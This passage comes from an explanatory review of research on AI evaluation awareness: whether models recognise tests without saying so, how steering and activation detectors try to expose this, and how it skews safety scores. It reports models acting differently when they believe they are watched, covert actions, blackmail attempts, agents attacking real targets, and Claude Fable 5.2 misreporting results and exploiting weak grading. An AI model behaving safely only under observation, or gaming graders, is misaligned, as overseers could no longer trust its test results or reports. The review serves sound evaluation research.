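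Steering with an implicit context direction produced more of the behaviour expected in tests, without a proportional increase in remarks about testing. This suggests that a model's recognition that it is being tested can influence its behaviour without being stated in the written trace. Further experiments indicated that stating the recognition also reinforced the change in behaviour.

The split is harder to achieve in a model not trained for it. The researchers tried nine ways of building a direction for Kimi-K2.5, the open-weight model that recognised tests most often in their survey. Four of these copied methods from Anthropic's system cards, and only the contrast between fictional and real scenarios carried over. That direction changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new direction, built from a nudge about evaluation, could raise or lower awareness, and it reduced harm at every strength.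 The researchers suggest that it captures the representation behind stating awareness, rather than harmfulness. If so, steering with it could stop the model from saying it is being tested without changing whether it believes so. Because harm fell whether awareness rose or fell, the change in awareness can't explain the whole effect.

### Steering or labelling

Steering still has an important advantage over searching for runs with B = 0, because researchers can steer a model on any task instead of relying on the unusual cases it happened to take for real. Suppose a suite has 80 dangerous scenarios that a model always recognises as tests and 20 plain ones that it takes for real. If it believed all 100 were real, it would misbehave in 30% of the dangerous scenarios and none of the plain ones, for an overall rate of 24%. Selecting runs with a perfect measure of belief would leave only the 20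 plain scenarios and give a rate of zero. Perfect steering would make the model take all 100 for real and recover the 24%.

A drawback of steering is that it may produce a state that never occurs naturally. A model that believes a real inbox is real has consistent reasons to, including ordinary names, unfinished conversations and years of dull email. A steered model reads the same suspicious material as before, but its activations are pushed towards a different conclusion. It might behave like a deployed model, or like one confused by evidence that doesn't fit that conclusion. Steering towards "deployment" also leaves open whether the model believes somebody is monitoring it.

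A model might notice the intervention, which would give it strong reason to conclude that it was being tested. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report when someone had added a direction to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of additions for concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms on unsteered controls, and named the concept 71.2% of the time. These models needed special training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models can do this.

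## Testing the detectors on a model with a built-in signal

To check whether a detector finds recognition that a model doesn't state, researchers need cases where they already know whether the model recognised that it was being evaluated. Ordinary models don't provide such cases. A model can recognise an evaluation without mentioning it in its reasoning trace, and a follow-up question can give it the idea that it was being evaluated. Knowing where a prompt came from also doesn't show whether the model thought it was a test.

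Labelling prompts by their origin instead of by the model's belief can make a worse detector look better. Suppose a model recognises a test in 60 of 100 benchmark questions and wrongly suspects one in 10 of 100 real chats. A detector that identified the model's belief perfectly would have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% when scored against the origin labels. A detector that responded only to benchmark layout would score 100% on both, although it would be wrong about the belief in 50 of the 200 cases.

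The type-hint model has a known signal, but only when it writes code. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted a signal that would work across subjects. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the section sign, §, in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. The earlier comparison of steering with prompting used this trained model. The sign then serves as a label for each case.

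### Training the model to mark tests

The first stage used 164,470 synthetic documents, about 90 million tokens. They describe a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models put § in an answer exactly once if they classify the interaction as an evaluation. After this stage the model used §, but it also reasoned at length about whether to do so, and more than half of its reasoning traces contained §.

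The second stage removed that reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues ran the model on ten benchmarks and on real conversations from WildChat. They kept the benchmark answers that contained § and the WildChat answers that did not. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then deleted any talk of evaluation or of the sign from the traces. The researchers trained the Qwen model on 5,000 edited examples, and then on 31,644 pairs to teach it to prefer the edited version to a rejected one. In half of these pairs, the rejected version also used § incorrectly, either omitting it from a benchmark answer or including it in a WildChat answer.

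The training reduced the model's remarks about being tested. Across 16 datasets, a judge model found remarks that a question looked like a test in 10.1% of the original model's traces and 3.4% of the trained model's. Remarks that the user meant to test the model fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. Of 714 judged outputs with the sign, at least 617 (86%) contained neither kind of remark, which left plenty of cases to study where the model apparently recognized a test without saying so.

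The selection of examples is more worrying, because the researchers filtered out benchmark questions that the model had taken for real and real chats that it had taken for tests. In the second stage, the model could therefore have learned to use § on benchmark material regardless of what it believed. The first-stage documents could have reinforced this, since they listed benchmark-style instructions, grading language and standardised wrappers as cues for an evaluation, although they also stated that single keywords were not enough and that the overall pattern mattered.

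### What the sign responds to

The researchers usually told the model in its system prompt that it belonged to the X100 series, which made it use the § sign more often. The table compares its use of § under that prompt and under a version that added that it was undergoing a capability evaluation. The first two columns show how often the original Qwen model mentioned a test in its reasoning.

| Dataset | Original model: "looks like a test question" | Original model: "the user is testing me" | § with no statement about testing | § when told of an evaluation |
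|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.5% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 44.5% | 1.5% | 63.2% | 83.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 4.0% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 51.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 14.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| SG-Bench (harmful requests in jailbreaks) | 6.0% | 29.5% | 19.8% | 82.0% |
| Triggers (harmful requests with fictitious names) | 8.0% | 27.0% | 4.8% | 87.9% |
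| Agentic Misalignment (blackmail and similar) | 4.5% | 13.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 7.5% | 9.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

As in the earlier comparison, denying the evaluation reduced the sign far more than mentioning deployment did, bringing it below 1% on every dataset. On the SG-Bench jailbreaks, for example, the rate fell from 19.8% to 0.4% when the prompt denied an evaluation, but only to 15.7% when it mentioned deployment.

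One sentence in the system prompt almost eliminated the § sign on MMLU, so the model does not simply add it to anything that looks like an exam. But the model might follow an explicit statement about evaluation when it gets one and otherwise go by the format of the question. This would produce much the same table even if the model formed no further view of its situation.

Donnelly and colleagues also compared the trained model's use of § with the original model's remarks on 3,176 matched prompts. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals the ordinary correlation coefficient when both variables are yes-or-no. The correlation was 0.42 for remarks that a question looked like a test. The trained model used § on 72.4% of the prompts that had drawn such a remark and on 16.5% of the rest. For suspicions about the user's intent, the correlation was −0.09, and the trained model used §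 on 10.6% of the prompts that had drawn one and on 23.7% of the rest.

The sign therefore tracks something like whether the prompt is a test question, not whether somebody is checking how the model behaves, which is mostly what a safety tester needs to know. The 0.42 is also weaker support than it may appear, because it pools datasets that differ greatly in both measures. On MMLU, the original model mentioned a test in about a third of its traces, but the trained model used § on practically every question, so the sign can't distinguish the prompts that drew those mentions from the rest.

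The § sign is sometimes missing even when the model says that it recognizes a test. In 119 of the judged traces, the model still mentioned that the question looked like a test, and § appeared with 93 of them. In another 12, it suggested that the user was testing it, and § appeared with only 4 of those.

The absence of § is even less informative in agentic tasks. In the blackmail scenarios, the model used § in only 0.4% of runs when the system prompt stated outright that it was being evaluated, so a run without § is no evidence that the model believed the situation was real. The researchers treat agentic tasks as outside the training distribution because their format differs so much from the training examples.

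### Three kinds of detector

The researchers tested linear probes and two newer tools, the Jacobian Lens and Activation Oracles. They built every detector on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what § means. They then read the trained model's activations at 11 points, from the first token of the user's message to a few tokens into the answer, always before § appeared. A good detector would give higher scores to runs that later contained § than to runs that didn't.

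Four of the ten probes came from contrasting prompts, including Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs. The other six came from passages in which a model remarks on a test, following Abdelnabi and Salem's approach.

The Jacobian Lens turns an activation into a list of words that it disposes the model to say, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For a given layer, they measured how a small change in each activation shifts the activations at the final layer, and averaged these effects over token positions and a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J, which stands in for all the layers in between. For an activation h, the lens computes

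lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. As a toy case without the rescaling, let h = (2, 1), and let J leave both numbers as they are except for adding half of the second to the first. Then J · h = (2.5, 1). If the score for "exam" is the first number and the score for "recipe" is the second, "exam" gets about 82% and "recipe" 18%.

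Anthropic has some evidence that the words the lens finds affect the model's behavior. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, the lens gave "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for about 30 such words from the model's activations. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. The UK institute's bookshelf result is a reason to be cautious about this evidence too.

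An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model that answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such copies on roughly a million examples. Some asked about a system prompt, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words before or after the point where an activation came from. To ask a question, researchers place the activation v over a dummy token in the oracle's prompt. The oracle's own activation h there becomes

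h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

so the added part always has the same length as h. Because the question goes to the oracle after the original run, it can't plant the idea of a test in that run. Donnelly and colleagues asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and compared the oracle's scores for the two answers.

Oracles have had some success at recovering hidden information. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

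### What the detectors found

All three kinds of detector did best at the last token before the reasoning begins. The table gives the AUROC at that point for the best version of each. EvalAwareBench is a set of harmful requests with signs of a test that researchers can add or remove.

| Dataset | Best probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
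| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No detector worked on all four datasets, and none did clearly better than chance on Triggers. An AUROC of 0.66 would also leave many errors among the cases labelled "believes deployment".

The BBH scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts § with an AUROC of 0.973. A detector can therefore score well on BBH by distinguishing between kinds of puzzle. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

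Donnelly and colleagues also scored 12 neutral directions, choosing a layer for each as they had for the probes. At the same point in the prompt, the 95th percentile of the neutral scores on each dataset had a median of 0.692, above the best probe's 0.661. This comparison is a little harsh on the probe, since a single neutral direction would seldom do well on every dataset. But the researchers picked the best of ten probes by its results on these same datasets, which helps the probe.

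Hua and colleagues' direction had a median of only 0.485, even though it was the most effective for steering this model. On WildChat, adding it raised the rate of § from 14.8% to 37.5%, while the probe's AUROC for predicting § was 0.477. A large push along a direction can evidently change what the model does even when small natural differences along it predict nothing. Successful steering is thus no guarantee that the same direction will work as a detector. (The steering and the probe used different layers, which may explain part of the difference.)

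The lens result depends heavily on the choice of words. The 0.717 comes from comparing a long list that includes "exam", "graded" and "benchmark" with words such as "customer" and "production". Gurnee and colleagues had used only "fictional" and "simulation", compared with a hundred unrelated words. Their score reached an AUROC of 0.853 on Claude Opus 4.6, but the labels came from a natural language autoencoder, so this measures how well two readings of the same activations agree. In the Qwen model, Donnelly and colleagues found that a version of the two-word score reached only 0.531 against the sign. "Fictional" fits a staged office drama better than an exam question, so the score may be low because the words don't match the kind of recognition being tested.

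The oracle is best compared with the same model before its oracle training. Asked in the same way, the untrained copy had a median of 0.362. However, the researchers had chosen the best of 18 ways to read the trained oracle's answers, and the untrained copy reached 0.580 when its best way was chosen too. The training therefore added about 0.05.

Other work has found similar weaknesses in oracles. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes "text inversion", in which an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers from that. On three tasks where text inversion couldn't help, such as predicting the answer to a sum before the model wrote it, publicly released oracles performed at or near chance. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) criticises the conversations and the text-prediction task in the standard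 training recipe, which Donnelly and colleagues used. It proposes using better conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions at once. The 0.632 may therefore be due more to that recipe than to the limits of oracles in general.

### Do low scores mean poor detectors?

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods do not yet reliably detect unstated recognition. Their results clearly show that these detectors can't predict § across datasets. The results are weaker evidence that the detectors fail to detect recognition itself, because errors in § as a sign of recognition lower the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose the model believes it is being tested in 100 cases and deployed in another 100, and § appears in 70 of the first group and 30 of the second. A detector that always read the belief correctly would have an AUROC of 0.70 for predicting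 §, in the same range as the medians above. Nobody knows how closely § follows this model's beliefs, so the real ceiling could be higher or lower.

There are signs that format influences the label. SG-Bench presents harmful requests in several forms. The model used § on 1.5% of the direct requests and on 18.9% of the multiple-choice versions. Most multiple-choice versions still went unmarked, so format can't be the whole explanation. Devbunova's design would test this more directly. If the trained model used § on real user prompts rewritten as benchmark questions, and omitted it on tests in conversational form, the sign would be following format. (It would still be possible that the model believes anything in that format is a test.)

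Chance may limit the scores as well. Donnelly and colleagues took one answer per prompt as the label, on the grounds that the rate of § hardly changed when they ran the same prompts eight times. But a stable overall rate is compatible with individual prompts that change their label from run to run. On 200 EvalAwareBench prompts the rate was 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs. If the same prompts had always received the sign, the rate would not have varied at all. If every prompt had an independent 11.9% chance each time, the standard deviation would be

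√(0.119 × 0.881 / 200) ≈ 2.3 points.

The observed figure is close to that, so on this dataset the sign may depend largely on chance. If so, no reading taken before the reasoning starts could predict it well. On BBH the corresponding figures are 1.1 and 3.4 points, so there the label seems to be mostly a stable property of the prompt. These estimates are rough because they come from only eight runs. Publishing how often each prompt kept its label would settle the question.

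Another objection is that the detectors were built on the original model. Later training may have moved the relevant directions, and it made the model's output much shorter, often by a factor of two to five. An evaluator could normally build a probe on the model under test. However, Karvonen and colleagues also trained their oracles only on original models and still recovered information that later training had added. Fitting a new probe to § wouldn't help much, because it might only detect when the model is about to write the sign.

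The researchers point out that this was an easy test in other respects. The cues were conspicuous, and the model signalled its recognition in the answer, though only with a symbol. Recognition could be harder to detect in a model that identified a staged inbox from small inconsistencies and gave no sign of it.

### Removing the statement and keeping the behaviour

Studies of type-hint models instead remove the model's remarks about a test and check whether its behaviour still depends on the setting. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (ICML 2026 workshop), removed the remarks by resampling, or regenerating parts of a trace until they no longer mentioned an evaluation. They measured the gap between the share of answers with type hints in evaluation-like settings and the share in matched deployment-like settings. If a model's behaviour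 depended entirely on its stated recognition of a test, no gap should have remained.

In the main model, based on Nemotron, a gap of 7.0 percentage points remained after resampling had removed every detectable remark. In a smaller model based on Qwen3.5, the gap was 65.3 points. This large difference suggests that how much the written statement matters depends on the model and how it learned the habit. Neither figure can be applied to a commercial model.

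A small study by the Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) helps explain how a gap can persist. Its simpler type-hint model, also based on Nemotron, wrote type hints in about 70% of evaluation runs and 12% of deployment runs. When the model reasoned freely, all of the excess came from runs in which it said it was being evaluated. After resampling, the runs that had mentioned an evaluation still contained type hints about half the time. That would put the overall rate at around 40%, compared with 25% when the prompt told the model not to reason.

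The higher figure after resampling suggests that some of the influence still passed through the written reasoning. For instance, a model might write about "professional coding standards" because it has recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation. The team distinguishes this from an explicit statement and from a direct effect that bypasses the written reasoning. A judge model that searches for remarks about tests would miss both unstated routes. The results were fairly sensitive to prompt wording, so the percentages are not general estimates.

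Kroiz and colleagues restarted a trace from different sentences, 50 times from each, to try to find where recognition arises. In one example with explicit evaluation cues, many restarts from early sentences went on to mention an evaluation. In another, with a neutral user message, early restarts usually didn't. A detector that reads only the start of a run might therefore work in the first case and find nothing in the second.

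Montoya and colleagues report better results for probes than Donnelly and colleagues do. Montoya's team trained its probes on non-coding contrasts between evaluation and deployment, then applied them to coding tasks after resampling. On the response tokens, the AUROC was 0.81 for the Nemotron model and 0.71 for the Qwen model. This is good evidence that the activations still differ between the two settings after the remarks are gone. But the settings differed by design, so a probe could score well by detecting cues from the prompt, even in runs where the model drew no conclusion from them. The § experiment is a harder test because a detector has to separate runs within a single dataset.

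## Safety scores in runs with and without stated recognition

No tool that reads activations can yet reliably detect when a model recognizes a test without stating it, so researchers have relied on what the model writes. They compare how safely the model behaves between runs whose reasoning traces mention a test and all other runs. The closest example is *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026), a joint study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute.

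Aranguri and Bloom ran open-weight models on about 19 safety benchmarks, made up of harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and harmful tasks for agents. GPT-5-mini flagged every trace that explicitly considered whether the model might be under evaluation, which was roughly 3% to 6% of runs. In those runs, the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the rest. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) describe the study's method in *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, and they reused its judge model and some of its benchmarks.

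Because so few runs are flagged, even the largest of these gaps has little effect on the overall score. If a share p of runs is flagged and the gap is g, the refusal rate over all runs exceeds the rate in the unflagged runs by p · g, which is between 0.03 × 3 ≈ 0.1 and 0.06 × 18 ≈ 1.1 percentage points. Recognition could inflate the score much more if the models also recognised a test in many of the unflagged runs without saying so, and refused more often in those runs too. It could also inflate the score by nothing if something else explains the gap.

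### Comparing runs of the same prompt

One such explanation is that the two sets of runs contain different mixes of prompts. Bharadwaj and Kirk warn that the prompts that lead a model to mention a test are often ones it tends to refuse anyway.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time when asked how to build a bomb and 30% of the time when asked for a fake product review, whether or not it mentions a test. In 100 runs of each, it mentions a test in 20 of the bomb runs and 10 of the review runs. It then refuses in 18 + 3 = 21 of the 30 runs where it mentions a test (70%) and in 72 + 27 = 99 of the 170 runs where it doesn't (58%). The 12-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of prompts in the two groups. A gap of this size would fall well within Aranguri and Bloom's range, and Bharadwaj and Kirk do not make clear whether that range comes from runs of the same prompt.

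Comparing runs of the same prompt removes this effect. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce one trace that mentions a test and another that doesn't. The within-prompt gap is the average, over prompts, of

refusal rate in the prompt's flagged runs − refusal rate in its unflagged runs

In the example it is zero for both prompts. Only prompts that have runs both with and without stated recognition can contribute, so the comparison excludes any scenario that a model always calls a test.

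Bharadwaj and Kirk calculated this gap for OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes versions saved during training. They used FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests with relatively realistic context. The gap varied widely between saved versions. Reinforcement learning seemed to increase it overall. The effect of supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, was less clear.

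Much of that variation may be noise. Bharadwaj and Kirk ran each of 100 FORTRESS prompts eight times. If a model mentions a test in 5% of runs whatever the prompt, only about 34% of prompts (1 − 0.95⁸) will have any run that mentions one, and most of those prompts will have just one such run. With a single run, the refusal rate can only be 0% or 100%.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) used far more runs per prompt, running Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 FORTRESS prompts. They chose the prompts that drew the most remarks about testing, and had a judge model sort the remarks by what Qwen thought the user was testing. The table gives refusal rates both pooled across all runs and averaged with each prompt weighted equally.

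| What the trace mentions | Share of runs | Refusal, pooled | Refusal, averaged by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| A test of abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| A test of safety limits | 10.9% | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% | 59.0% |
| A test of no stated kind | 4.0% | 77.2% | 69.8% |

In the pooled figures, Qwen's refusal rate was 45 points higher when it mentioned a test of its safety limits than when it mentioned no test. Counting every prompt equally reduces the difference to 35 points, so the mix of prompts accounts for some of the pooled difference. Six of the 55 prompts never produced a remark about safety limits alone, so even the equally weighted averages don't fully compare responses to the same prompts.

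On these prompts, Qwen refused in 44.7% of all runs, ten percentage points above the rate in runs where it didn't mention a test. But Zhuang and Aranguri chose the prompts because they led Qwen to mention being tested, so we can't assume the same gap across a whole benchmark.

Even a gap in safety scores between runs of the same prompt does not establish that recognising a test made the model more cautious. In some runs, the model may happen to begin its reasoning with an alarming detail of the request, which may lead it both to remark that the user is probing its limits and to refuse. A reader who replied to Bharadwaj and Kirk quoted flagged remarks of this kind, including one about someone testing the AI's boundaries. Real users also test an AI's boundaries, so a model could write such a remark while believing that the conversation is real.

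OLMo may also have learned the remark and the refusal together from its training data. Bharadwaj and Kirk examined 6,735 safety prompts from that data. In the supervised stage, the responses came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of them mentioned the possibility of a test. A model trained to imitate such responses could learn to write about tests when it refuses, without drawing any conclusion about its own situation.

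### Deleting and inserting the remarks

Researchers can test for causation by editing the trace. They can cut it off before the remark and let the model continue, or insert a remark into a trace that had none.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that a model's saying it is being evaluated makes little difference to its safety scores. They compared open-weight reasoning models' own runs with and without such remarks, and also wrote remarks into traces. Heidari and colleagues report that stated recognition had a limited causal effect on the models' behavior on benchmarks. Donnelly and colleagues report at most small effects from inserting or removing it.

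Aranguri and Bloom reached a different conclusion about Kimi K2.5. They sampled new continuations from just before and just after the sentence that mentions a test, keeping the prompt and earlier reasoning the same. Zhuang and Aranguri report that the sentence itself changed how often Kimi complied. Heidari and colleagues describe the result as a causal increase in refusals on FORTRESS.

When Zhuang and Aranguri tried the same experiment on Qwen3-32B, the model kept putting the remark back. In 66% of the continuations from before the sentence, Qwen went on to write another remark of the same kind. This makes the effect look smaller than it is. If the remark raises refusal by δ and the model rewrites it in a share g of the "before" continuations, the measured difference is only

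(1 − g) · δ

With g = 0.66, a true effect of 30 points would appear as about 10 points. An experimenter can avoid this underestimate by discarding the continuations in which the remark returns, but the remaining continuations may be unusual in other ways.

Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted short remarks about testing into Qwen traces that had contained none. They tried 11 phrasings, five about abilities and six about safety, and compared each with the generic "The user is testing me." Ten of the 11 changed behaviour in the predicted direction, but the paper is inconsistent about what that direction was. In one passage they report that the safety remarks increased compliance, and in another that these remarks produced more refusals than the ability remarks. More refusals would fit the table above. They compared the remarks only with one another, so the experiment doesn't show how Qwen would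 have behaved with no remark.

Editing the model's reasoning had a clearer effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research and OpenAI study of covert actions, which a model conceals from the people it works for. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert actions increased when recognition of the test was removed from the model's reasoning and decreased when it was added. Part of the improvement after anti-scheming training may therefore have come from the model noticing tests more often.

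This need not conflict with Knecht and colleagues' result. A request for bomb-making instructions is objectionable whether or not anyone is watching, so thinking it is being tested may give the model little extra reason to refuse. The model has much more reason to care who is watching when an action works only if nobody notices.

### How a split and an edit can disagree

For the same model and prompt, safety scores can differ between runs that mention the test and runs that don't, even if adding or removing the mention doesn't change the scores. Suppose a model recognises a test in 40 of 100 runs, and refuses in 80% of those 40 and 40% of the other 60. It mentions the test in 20 of the 40 runs where it recognises it, and the mention has no effect on whether it refuses.

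The 20 runs with a remark then have a refusal rate of 80%. The other 80 consist of 20 silent recognitions, with 16 refusals, and 60 runs that the model took for real, with 24, so their rate is 50%. A researcher who splits the runs by remark finds a 30-point gap. A researcher who deletes the remarks finds no change at all, because the recognition is still there. The true effect of recognition is 40 points, and neither researcher has measured it. (Something similar happened in Montoya and colleagues' type-hint models, which kept part of their test behaviour after losing the remarks.)

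Inserting a remark has a different weakness, because the model has to continue from a sentence it didn't write. It may disregard the sentence if it doesn't fit the rest of the trace, or it might treat it as a hint about the expected answer. The effect could therefore be small because the model never adopted the belief, or large because the sentence worked more like an instruction.

### Neurons that affect both remarks and refusals

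Recognition and refusal can also occur together because they share parts of the network. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this in individual neurons of the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, more strongly when the neuron is more active.

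The researchers ranked neurons by how much their activation differed between sentences that mention a test and other sentences in the same traces. They then held the top-ranked neurons at their average activation from the other sentences while the model ran. Without this change, models stated that they recognized a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 neurons this way cut the rate to at most 1.4%, while fixing randomly chosen neurons had little effect. They repeated the procedure on three versions of OLMo 3.

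QwQ also refused less often after the change, even in runs without any remark about a test. The loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. Feng and colleagues found that the neurons' fixed directions partly overlap with the direction that makes the model refuse. When they preserved the overlapping part and blocked the rest, about half of the lost refusals came back, while the remarks stayed suppressed. Only three of the 147 sentences they used to find the neurons contained explicit refusal wording, so the overlap isn't simply a result of refusals in those sentences.

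If these shares can be added, more than 40% of the fall remains unexplained. Unstated recognition might account for it, and Feng and colleagues have some evidence that their intervention weakens such recognition. On prompts where the model had not yet begun to reason, fixing 30,000 of the neurons lowered the score of a test-recognition probe by 1.98. But fixing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so the choice of neurons accounts for less than half of the drop. Feng and colleagues built the probe using the method of Nguyen and colleagues, so the doubts about what such probes detect apply here too.

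For QwQ, then, a split by remark would probably find more refusals in the flagged runs even if the remarks did nothing.

### Effects that a split can miss or reverse

A model might behave better in tests without mentioning them. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed. According to Heidari and colleagues, the models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without stating that they recognised the tests. A judge model would put all these runs in the unflagged group, so comparing flagged and unflagged runs would not reveal the effect.

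It's less clear that these models recognised the tests. A model trained on documents about how evaluations are designed may also learn which answers count as safe, and it could then give such answers in both tests and real use. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether the trained models also behaved more safely in real use.

The title of a post by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, suggests that recognition can also make behaviour worse. The essay *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites the post among examples of models that state false beliefs while pursuing apparent success at a task. The essay mainly concerns two reported incidents in which Claude agents attacked real targets on the internet during cybersecurity tests, sometimes apparently believing the targets were simulated.

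On tasks where believing it is being evaluated makes a model less careful, misbehaviour would be more common in the flagged runs, and discarding those runs would make the model look safer. That correction would be fair if the model made this mistake only in tests. The essay argues that a persistent tendency to form such beliefs against the evidence should itself count as an alignment failure, because the model could also act on them in the real world.

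If recognition reduces harmful answers in one suite of tasks and encourages reckless hacking in another, pooling the suites could bring the average gap in safety scores close to zero and hide both effects.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the direction of the effect

Anthropic's published scores for evaluation awareness come close to a label for splitting runs by recognition. An investigator model with tools for reading activations reviews each automated audit transcript, and a judge model assigns a score out of 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the recognition to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

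The score doesn't show whether Mythos made a better or worse choice than it otherwise would have. LessWrong user cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

Comparing misbehaviour in the 43% of runs with misbehaviour in the rest would not fully answer the question, because the split would partly sort runs by behaviour instead of belief. A transcript in which Mythos recognised the test but behaved as usual should score below 6.

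### One added line and Claude Fable 5.2

Changing the prompt avoids the need to sort runs. In November 2026, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* tested two Claude models in a "honeypot", a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Some runs began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The table shows how often each model cheated.

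| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 seems to be the first model whose cheating depends on whether someone tells it about the test, according to peralice. If so, its ordinary score may be misleading as well, because it probably suspects a test in some runs without the line. Suppose the line makes Fable 5.2 recognise every run as a test and changes nothing else, so that r₁ = 7%. If the model takes a share q of the ordinary runs for real, its cheating rate in those runs is

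r₀ = 7% + 27% / q

That gives an r₀ of 34% if the model takes every ordinary run for real (q = 100%), and 61% if it takes half of them for real (q = 50%). Since r₀ can't exceed 100%, q would have to be at least 29%.

However, the line probably changes something else, because it tells the model that the benchmark measures behaviour. That could alert the model that the shortcut is a trap or remind it not to cheat. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), stating only that an agent was being evaluated did not significantly affect its behaviour, but stating what the evaluation measured did. Repeating peralice's test with a line that mentions a benchmark but not behaviour would help to separate the effect of mentioning an evaluation from that of naming what it measures.

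The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Because such runs are expensive, the comparison uses only one change to the prompt, which peralice chose as the most telling from an earlier set of experiments. According to peralice, the added line is also very obvious and unlike what the model would normally see. The 27-point figure is therefore not an estimate of the typical effect of telling Fable 5.2 about a test.

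Other results from the post make Fable 5.2's low cheating rates look less reassuring. On a broader set of honeypots, it cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. In most environments, it cheated in almost no runs. peralice at first thought the grader had flagged the few runs by mistake, but found on closer reading that Fable 5.2 had misreported its work, giving numbers slightly different from the ones in its code.

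Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable grading, by moving an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader timed and tuning its solution to the test cases. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement is limited to a narrower kind of exploit. Fable 5.2 may avoid planted shortcuts because it recognises the test, or because a planted shortcut is more obviously forbidden than a loophole in the grading.

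The post's original title was "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid". After a comment from Tim Hua, who had led the work on steering the type-hint model, peralice changed the title and is no longer sure that the description is true. The experiment could not have shown that Fable 5.2 is paranoid, because a paranoid model would suspect tests in real work, and the statement Fable 5.2 responded to was true.

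## OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use

Researchers need records of real use to find out whether a test score carries over to it, and OpenAI has these records for its own models. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test and at similar moments in real work. All six behaved worse in the test, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

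### Matching the test to real decisions

In the test, an agent working on a long task encounters a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. The agent succeeds if it respects the warning. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the real cases came from de-identified sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

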